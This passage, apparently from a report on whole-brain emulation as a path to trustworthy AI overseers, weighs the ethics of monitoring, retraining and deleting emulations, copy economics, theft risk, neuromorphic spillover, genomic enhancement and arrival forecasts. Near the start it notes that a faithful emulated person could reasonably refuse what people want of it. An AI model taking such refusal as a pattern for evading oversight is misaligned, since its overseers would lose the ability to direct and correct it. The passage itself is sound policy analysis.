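Controlling an emulation also conflicts with treating it well. AI companies monitor, retrain, restart and delete their models. At the 2023 workshop, the philosopher Robert Long described emulations as an easy case for moral consideration because they are so similar to humans (Foresight Institute summarises his talk). If he is right, using those controls on an emulation could amount to imprisoning or killing a person. Salamon accepts that moral objections might rule out some of the tests and tightly controlled roles she describes.

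A project that gave up these controls would have to rely on the emulation's good character and on laws like those that apply to everyone else. The emulation would have its own goals, as any person does, and might want pay, privacy, contact with the donor's family or a different job. An aligned AI is supposed to do what people want of it, but a faithful copy of a person could reasonably refuse.

### Competition and cost

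The economist Robin Hanson, whom Eon lists as an adviser, has studied what would happen if emulations became cheap. At the 2023 workshop he predicted that most would be copies of the most productive people, working long hours for subsistence wages. As long as an emulated worker earns more than its hardware costs, someone can profit by making another copy. The extra copies push wages down until they barely cover the cost of running an emulation.

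Hanson doesn't think this world would be entirely bad, since its inhabitants would have no hunger or disease and could enjoy virtual luxuries. But it would preserve human values poorly. Employers would copy the workers who produced the most for the least money, and those workers might not be the kindest or most trustworthy. Someone who insisted on time for friends would lose work to a copy that didn't. If editing became possible, firms could also remove traits that reduced output, which is how Salamon expects competition to erode human values.

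Laws could limit copying or guarantee emulations a minimum income, though firms might move to countries without such laws. For now, hardware is too expensive for the problem to arise.

The same cost is an obstacle to using emulations as trusted overseers of AI. Jacob Cannell, an independent researcher, argued at the 2023 workshop that emulation would be economically viable only if it cost no more in total than AGI. Someone might pay much more for a person's judgement on a single important decision, but it would be cheaper to hire the original person and give them good AI tools. An emulation would be worth the extra cost mainly when the work needed several copies of one expert, or needed to be done faster than a biological brain can work.

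An emulation would also be an inefficient starting point for more powerful AI. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, told the Carboncopies workshop that emulation was a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and that an engineered system should do better. Developers can choose an engineered system's structure and test it as they build it, whereas an emulation copies a structure that evolved. A company that improved its emulations slowly and carefully would therefore need some protection, such as an international agreement to stop building stronger AI, from rivals who didn't use emulations.

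### Theft and security

Stealing an emulation would mean kidnapping a person, and the thief could put copies of that person to work. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that the danger depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can keep others from using their processors. If computing power is easy to steal, someone could seize enough to run many copies of an emulation, which could upset the balance of power between countries.

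The size of an emulation offers some protection against theft at first. Copying 3.5 petabytes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take about 32 days, and the thief would then need tens of thousands of processors to run the copy. Faster networks and cheaper memory would gradually remove both obstacles.

Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner. If computers were still slow and expensive, the number of emulations would grow gradually and governments would have time to respond. If scientists finished the method only after hardware had become 1,000 times cheaper, the money once needed to run one emulation would run 1,000 on the first day. The two also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start. Their reasoning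 is probably that a larger initial population would be harder for one person or group to control.

They tentatively recommend open research and free software, provided the computers running emulations can be kept secure. Openness would make it harder for one group to monopolise the technology. But at the 2023 workshop, the alignment researcher Lisa Thiergart stressed the need to keep some technical insights confidential. Sharing everything might prevent a monopoly on emulations but also help AI companies make their own systems more capable.

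### Whether emulation research would produce brain-inspired AI first

To build an emulation, researchers have to learn a great deal about how brains learn and decide. AI developers could use some of this knowledge to build neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods but isn't a faithful model of it. Bostrom thinks efforts to achieve emulation would probably produce neuromorphic AI before even a crude emulation.

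Nick Bostrom considers neuromorphic AI an undesirable route to superintelligence because its builders could succeed without fully understanding what they had built. It would have some of the brain's abilities but not necessarily its sympathy or restraint. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argues that work on emulation tends to bring about neuromorphic AI, and the reverse, which he calls "technology coupling". Funding emulation for safety might therefore produce neuromorphic AI, which is less safe.

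Bostrom also points out that emulation would not remove the need to make AI safe. Emulated researchers could later build artificial superintelligence, so humanity would face the risks of emulation and then those of AI. Reaching emulation first would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk from AI by more than the risk it added.

An example with invented numbers shows how these arguments combine. Suppose ordinary AI development has a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and neuromorphic AI has a 30 percent chance. If emulation comes first, the risk is about 10 percent, with 5 percent from the emulations and 5 percent from the AI that follows. Suppose also that a push for emulation leads to neuromorphic AI with probability s and otherwise succeeds. The overall risk is 30s + 10(1 − s) percent, which is below 20 percent only if s is less than one half. The push could also produce neither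 technology before ordinary AGI arrives, which would leave the risk at 20 percent.

A 2026 essay argues more strongly against emulation research. Its author, who claims no expertise in neuroscience, accepts that a true human emulation would be at least mostly aligned and well worth its risks, but objects to partial emulations, such as an accurate long-term model of a single neuron, or a working model of cortex without the drives that make people humane. AI developers could combine such a part with machine learning, enlarge it and train it for their own purposes. The author therefore thinks that solving anywhere from 5 to 95 percent of the problems of emulation would do harm, and that a project is much more likely to stop in that range than to finish.

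The essay discusses two ways around the problem. A project could work in secret until it had a complete emulation, but it would need many specialists for many years, and some would probably leave and take what they knew with them. Or it could copy brains without trying to understand them, but this would require simulating far more physical detail than any computer could handle, so researchers would soon have to look for simpler rules. Even with a pure copying method, others could copy just a useful piece of cortex instead of a whole brain.

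Some proponents welcome the spillover into AI. Andregg lists discovering the "intelligence algorithms" that evolution produced as one of three purposes of emulation. Koene (2024), in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, recommends emulation research as a hedge because, if larger computers alone don't produce AGI, progress might depend on insights from the brain, especially about how its regions work together. The critics want to keep these same insights from AI developers.

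But at the Carboncopies workshop, Sandberg and Koene concluded that emulation might not help AI research much, because it depends on copying how neurons work, and modellers can do that without discovering what larger circuits compute. AI has also borrowed little from recent neuroscience, despite tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex. The essay argues in response that neuroscience has not yet got far enough to be useful, and that a project close to a working emulation would be different.

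Another objection is that the risk varies greatly between kinds of emulation research. A connectome shows the brain's connections at one moment, but building a better learning program requires knowing how they change. Detailed maps of the hypothalamus could help researchers understand where human kindness comes from, which AI companies don't need to know to build more capable systems. Mapping therefore looks less dangerous than research on plasticity. But an emulation that can learn needs plasticity too, so a project that avoided this research would have to give up the kind of emulation that proponents want.

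By one informal estimate, spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience contributes little to AI and emulation is a small part of neuroscience. The estimate is very uncertain, and it describes average spending, so it wouldn't apply to a project that made a major discovery about learning.

Critics also have a reply to the claim that AI companies no longer need to learn from the brain. To outthink AI and protect people from it, an emulation would need some ability that AI lacks, and the research would reveal that ability to AI developers. If AI already has every such ability, an emulation would add little. This dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who wants emulations for their intelligence, but less so for someone who wants one for its values, since an emulation no more capable than existing AI could still be a more trustworthy judge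 of what people want.

### Comparison with genomic enhancement

Bostrom suggests that the most attractive path to superintelligence may be to enhance people biologically first, for example through genetic engineering. He doesn't expect enhanced people to keep up with machines. Enhanced people would probably make superintelligent AI arrive sooner, because more intelligent researchers would make faster progress in computer science. He still thinks it would be better on balance for more competent people to manage the transition to superintelligence.

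Genomic enhancement has an advantage as a source of trustworthy minds because it starts with an ordinary human brain. Biological development supplies the drives and the rules of learning, so nobody has to discover and program them. The child grows up among other people, and parents, teachers and colleagues have many years to get to know their character. An enhanced adult would still think at biological speed and have one body, and nobody could make 1,000 copies of them overnight.

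An enhanced person could still have bad values. Selecting for a high polygenic score for intelligence doesn't select for honesty or kindness, and strong selection might change personality in ways that studies haven't measured. Some enhanced people might choose to build more powerful AI instead of making it safe. But they would be different individuals who could disagree with and restrain one another, and they would gain influence over decades. Copying an emulation would copy its flaws, while enhanced people would share a flaw only if the same genetic changes had caused it in each of them.

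The main counterargument is that the child can't consent to the risks, whereas an emulation project can start with an adult volunteer. If a stronger method went wrong, it could cause lifelong illness, or illness that appeared only in middle age. Parents and funders might also put heavy pressure on a child they had created to solve a particular problem.

A faithful emulation that remained trustworthy would itself be an aligned AI, but it would be limited to human abilities until someone changed it. Genomic enhancement would still leave alignment to be solved, although the people it produced might be better at solving it.

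## When a human emulation might arrive

Published estimates for the first human emulation range from the 2040s to the next century. They use different definitions of success, and nearly all assume that emulation is possible. Most current forecasts put AGI earlier, and AGI could shorten the remaining work on emulation to about a year or somewhat longer.

### Early forecasts

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made one of the most optimistic forecasts. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), he extrapolated technology trends to the point where people could emulate a brain, and argued in 2005 that AGI would arrive around 2029. AGI may still arrive by then, but almost certainly not through emulation, since nobody has mapped even a mouse brain.

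In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom expected human emulation before the middle of the century if modelling the voltages and currents in each neuron was detailed enough. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* puts it at very roughly mid-century, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary on LessWrong.

Sarma and colleagues cite the roadmap for the estimate that emulation has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2064. That estimate almost certainly comes from a later model by Sandberg alone, and it assumes that emulation will arrive eventually.

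### Sandberg's model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 possible futures by choosing random values for everything he was unsure of. In each future, emulation arrives when the last of three requirements is met:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

For hardware, the program picks a level of detail, usually close to modelling voltages and currents, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It then finds the year when that budget buys enough computing power. It assumes that serious work on scanning starts at a random time within 30 years and succeeds about 10 years later, with a standard deviation of 10 years. The time needed for neuroscience is much more uncertain, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

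Emulation arrived before 2064 in half of the futures where it arrived at all, and before 2040 in only 2.4 percent of them. But in 20 percent of all futures, computers never became cheap enough, which lowers the overall chance of emulation by 2064 to 40 percent. Even this estimate assumes that brains can be emulated and that neuroscientists will eventually learn how to turn a scan into a working model.

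The result depends heavily on how computing power grows. Sandberg tried three versions:

| Growth of computing power | Futures in which hardware is never good enough | Median arrival | Middle half of arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off, fitted to 2006 data | 20% | 2064 | 2053–2080 |
| Levels off, fitted to 2001 data | 51% | 2059 | 2047–2074 |
| Grows exponentially without limit | none | 2115 | 2101–2129 |

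*Computing cost floor soon*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog, objects to the assumption that computing costs will soon reach a floor. In the version with a median arrival date of 2059, costs approach that floor by about 2040. When Sandberg removed the floor in a test, emulation arrived later, but only because his exponential curve followed the slow long-term trend instead of the faster progress after 2000. A steeper curve would make emulation arrive earlier.

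In the main version of Sandberg's model, hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56 percent of simulated futures, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. Hardware now looks less likely to be last, because the supercomputer El Capitan already has enough memory for a model of a human brain with five compartments per neuron. If that much detail is enough, the arrival date depends mostly on Sandberg's figures for scanning and neuroscience, which he describes as guesses.

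Which requirement is met last also affects how much warning people would get. If it is hardware, researchers will emulate small animals years before they can afford the hardware to emulate a human. If it is neuroscience, a breakthrough could come suddenly after a long period of no apparent progress.

### A scenario study and three surveys

Eth, Foust and Whale asked in *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century* (2013) whether emulation was plausible by 2063. Their demanding definition requires the copy to keep a person's thoughts, feelings, memories and skills. Their four scenarios vary by whether engineers can make tiny probes that collect data inside a living brain, and whether the culture around emulation is cooperative or competitive. They judged the most likely scenario to be one in which emulation succeeds and people use it fairly cooperatively.

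Even the most likely of four scenarios could have a probability well below 50%. The dependence on probes is also a weakness, because current plans rely on scanning dead tissue instead.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that people sometimes cite as evidence about emulation's prospects. Respondents could select one or more approaches that they thought might contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Overall, 29 percent chose emulation. The share was 46 percent among participants at two AGI conferences and zero among the most-cited AI researchers.

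The contrast is large, but only 29 of the 100 most-cited researchers replied. If those 29 were a random sample, a result of zero could still occur with about 10 percent of the whole group favouring emulation. The AGI participants were also an unusual group, because they had attended Oxford conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, and Bostrom had co-written the emulation roadmap. The survey's median date of 2040 for a 50 percent chance of such a machine covers every approach, so it is not a forecast for emulation.

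An older poll that Müller and Bostrom reproduce comes closer to giving dates. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 89 people said when they expected scientists to understand the brain's "mental steps" well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. About half chose 50 years or less (by 2056), and 21 percent chose never. Emulation might not require this understanding.

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts about computers with subjective experience. The experts considered brain simulations the type most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but expected machine-learning systems to have it first. The sample probably overrepresented people who take digital minds seriously, which makes their doubts that emulation will arrive first more notable.

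### Schons's dates for flies, mice and people

In the most recent detailed forecast, Schons thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's or a larval zebrafish's, between 2029 and 2034. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s.

He calls these dates optimistic. A mouse emulation could easily take 10 years longer and a human one 20 to 50 years longer, which would put the human emulation between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. He based the forecast on technology trends and dozens of conversations with experts. It depends on much more funding than the field has now and on software taking over nearly all proofreading.

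The definition of success is also uncertain. Schons says a viable emulation must include changes in wiring, but the minimum definition he published with Zanichelli and colleagues in 2025 doesn't require them. A model could therefore meet that definition long before anyone builds an emulation that can learn and do research.

| Forecast | What counts as success | Result | Most important assumption |
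|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | a working model of a human brain | before mid-century | voltages and currents are enough detail |
| Eth and colleagues, 2013 | a person's mind and memories intact | plausible by 2063, no probability | probes can record inside living brains |
| Sandberg, 2014 | one human emulation running in real time | 50% by 2064, if it ever arrives | how computing power grows |
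| Schons, 2026 | a convincing generic human model | late 2040s, perhaps 20 to 50 years later | small-brain emulations work and funding grows |

### What prediction markets can add

Prediction markets are a poor guide to events this far away. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a human emulation exists in 2064. A trader who was certain it would pay out but could earn 4 percent a year elsewhere would pay only about 23 cents for it now. The price would therefore understate the trader's confidence unless the market paid interest.

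Forecasting sites that award points instead of money avoid this problem, but nobody will be able to score their long-range forecasts for decades. Sarma and colleagues say that even in AGI forecasting, too few questions have resolved to show which forecasters are reliable. A question about emulation also needs to define exactly what counts as one. After Eon's announcement in March 2026, a loosely worded market on uploading a fly could have resolved either way.

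### Which would come first

Users of prediction markets and forecasting sites show more interest in AGI than in emulation, and the dates they give for AGI are mostly earlier than those for emulation. Sarma and colleagues reported in early 2026 that prediction markets and models based on computing trends put AGI in the 2030s. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032, about 15 years before Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation.

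The order isn't certain. A large 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, which is close to Schons's date. But that median was 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before.

Genomic enhancement would probably also come after AGI, since the first child from the stronger methods might turn 20 between 2057 and 2065. Schons's optimistic date for emulation is earlier, but his more cautious range begins slightly later.

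If AGI arrives first, it could help researchers find better polygenic scores and solve the epigenetic problem. Genomic enhancement would still require waiting about 20 years for the children to grow up, while emulation has no comparable wait.

### How quickly emulation could follow AGI

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo posted on LessWrong, estimates how long emulation would take if very capable AI were already available. Its author worked extensively with the AI model Claude, which wrote most of the appendices, and calls the calculations rough. Such AI could trace neurons, design experiments and improve simulations very quickly, but it could not make cells grow or chemicals spread through tissue much faster.

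| Stage | Time needed | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons and synapses change | 3–12 months | two to four batches of cultured neurons, each taking 1–3 months to mature |
| Scan, emulate and test a mouse | 2–4 months | each correction takes weeks to months |
| Scan and reconstruct a human brain | 2–4 months | fixing, expanding, staining and imaging the tissue |

Most of these stages have to happen in order. Researchers need to know some of the rules of change before a mouse test can tell them much, and they would want a mouse emulation to work before destroying a human brain. The stages add up to 7 to 20 months. The author gives about six months as the very optimistic limit and thinks more than a year is more realistic. Tests on monkeys or other species would add more time.

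At 16,000 scope-years, imaging a human brain in two to four months would take 48,000 to 96,000 microscopes of a type nobody has yet built. Manufacturers currently make a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. The memo estimates that parts for each new microscope would cost $50,000 to $100,000, which puts the total for parts at $2.4 billion to $9.6 billion. The project could build the microscopes while its neurons matured, but only if it committed the money before the mouse test succeeded.

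Testing could take longer than the time given in the table. A test lasting one simulated year would take more than two months even at five times human speed, and researchers might have to repeat it after correcting a fault.

AI might also find a much faster way to scan. The author doubts this, because any method has to read petabytes of detail from throughout the brain, but admits they haven't examined the alternatives closely. The estimate also assumes AI can remove almost every delay that isn't physical, but the first AGI might not be that capable.

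Schons is more sceptical about how much AI could speed up the work. He points to dozens of interdependent steps, and to skills that people learn only through years of laboratory practice. His forecast doesn't assume superhuman AI, so it doesn't directly contradict the memo, but the two views imply different things about the decades of work that remain. Capable AI could remove that time if most of it goes on finding out what to do, but even very capable AI would need many years if most of it goes on slow experiments that often fail.

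### What $100 million would change

If AI will eventually do most of the work, money spent now may have little effect on when emulation arrives. The memo estimates how much sooner emulation would come after AGI if a donor spent $100 million beforehand. It takes the time that all emulation research before AGI would save and multiplies it by the donor's share of the spending.

| Years until AGI | Other spending on emulation before AGI | Donor's share | Time saved by the whole field | Time saved by the donor |
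|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 months | 0.25 months |
| 5 | $250 million | 30% | 1 month | 0.3 months |
| 10 | $600 million | 15% | 2 months | 0.3 months |
| 20 | $3 billion | 3% | 3 months | 0.1 months |

The donor therefore gains at most about nine days. This figure depends little on when AGI arrives, because a longer wait gives the field time to achieve more but makes the donor's share smaller.

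The author then asks when nine days could matter. If companies kept improving AI after AGI, it would be far ahead by the time an emulation was ready. The case for emulation therefore depends on a worldwide halt to AI development that lasts long enough to finish one. Suppose the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, an emulation takes T months to build, and the donor brings it forward by Δ months. The chance that the donation makes the difference between finishing before the collapse and finishing after it is approximately:

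V = hΔe^(−hT)

With T at 12 months and Δ at 0.3, V is at most 0.9 percent, which it reaches when the halt lasts 12 months on average. If the halt lasts five years on average, V falls to 0.4 percent, because emulation would probably arrive in time anyway. If it lasts three months, V is 0.2 percent, because the halt would probably collapse too soon. The author uses 0.3 percent.

The other inputs are guesses. The author gives a 10 percent chance that emulations would be useful for safety at all and, if so, a 10 percent chance that world politics would allow a halt. In that case, having emulations in time would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Multiplying everything gives:

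0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000003

So the $100 million would reduce the risk by about three in a million. A $10 million donation would reduce it more per dollar, because the author expects it to save half as much time for a tenth of the money. A $1 billion donation would save only about half a month.

The time saved by the whole field is one of the weakest inputs. If AGI were five years away and research before then saved six months instead of one, the donor would save 1.8 months and the benefit would be six times as large. Research could save that much if it worked out most of the rules of plasticity before AGI, since working them out is potentially the longest stage after AGI. The author considers this unlikely because almost nobody works on the problem and solving it may need near-AGI tools.

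The estimate covers only the risks around the arrival of AGI and superintelligence. It leaves out medical benefits and longer-term uses of emulations, so it doesn't show that the research is a poor investment for other purposes.

### If funding grew or AI slowed down

The author accepts that emulation could come much sooner if it received hundreds of billions of dollars, as AI does, but doubts that anyone will spend that much on it before AGI. The field is also too small to use a sudden increase in funding well, because hiring, training and building laboratories take years. The author expects such an increase to have almost no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away.

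Slower AI progress would make early funding more important. The 12-month building time applies only if AGI already exists and can do most of the work. If governments stopped AI development before AGI, people would have to finish emulation themselves, probably over decades.

For example, suppose emulation is 20 years away, and spending $100 million, several years' worth of current funding, would bring it forward by one year. If the halt lasted 20 years on average, the chance that the extra year made the difference would be about 2 percent, or six times the memo's figure. If the halt lasted five years on average, the chance would be only 0.4 percent, because the halt would probably end long before the emulation was ready. A halt of a few years would do little to strengthen the case for emulation.

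If the halt took the form of a treaty restricting large computing clusters, governments would have to exempt emulation, and inspectors would need to make sure that nobody used the same hardware to train AI.

Genomic enhancement would need a longer halt than emulation would if emulation arrived by Schons's optimistic date of 2048. A halt with a 5 percent chance of ending each year would have about a one in three chance of lasting until 2048, and a 20 percent chance of lasting until 2057, when the first children from the stronger genomic methods might turn 20. It would have only about a 12 percent chance of lasting until the late 2060s, the early end of Schons's more cautious range for emulation.
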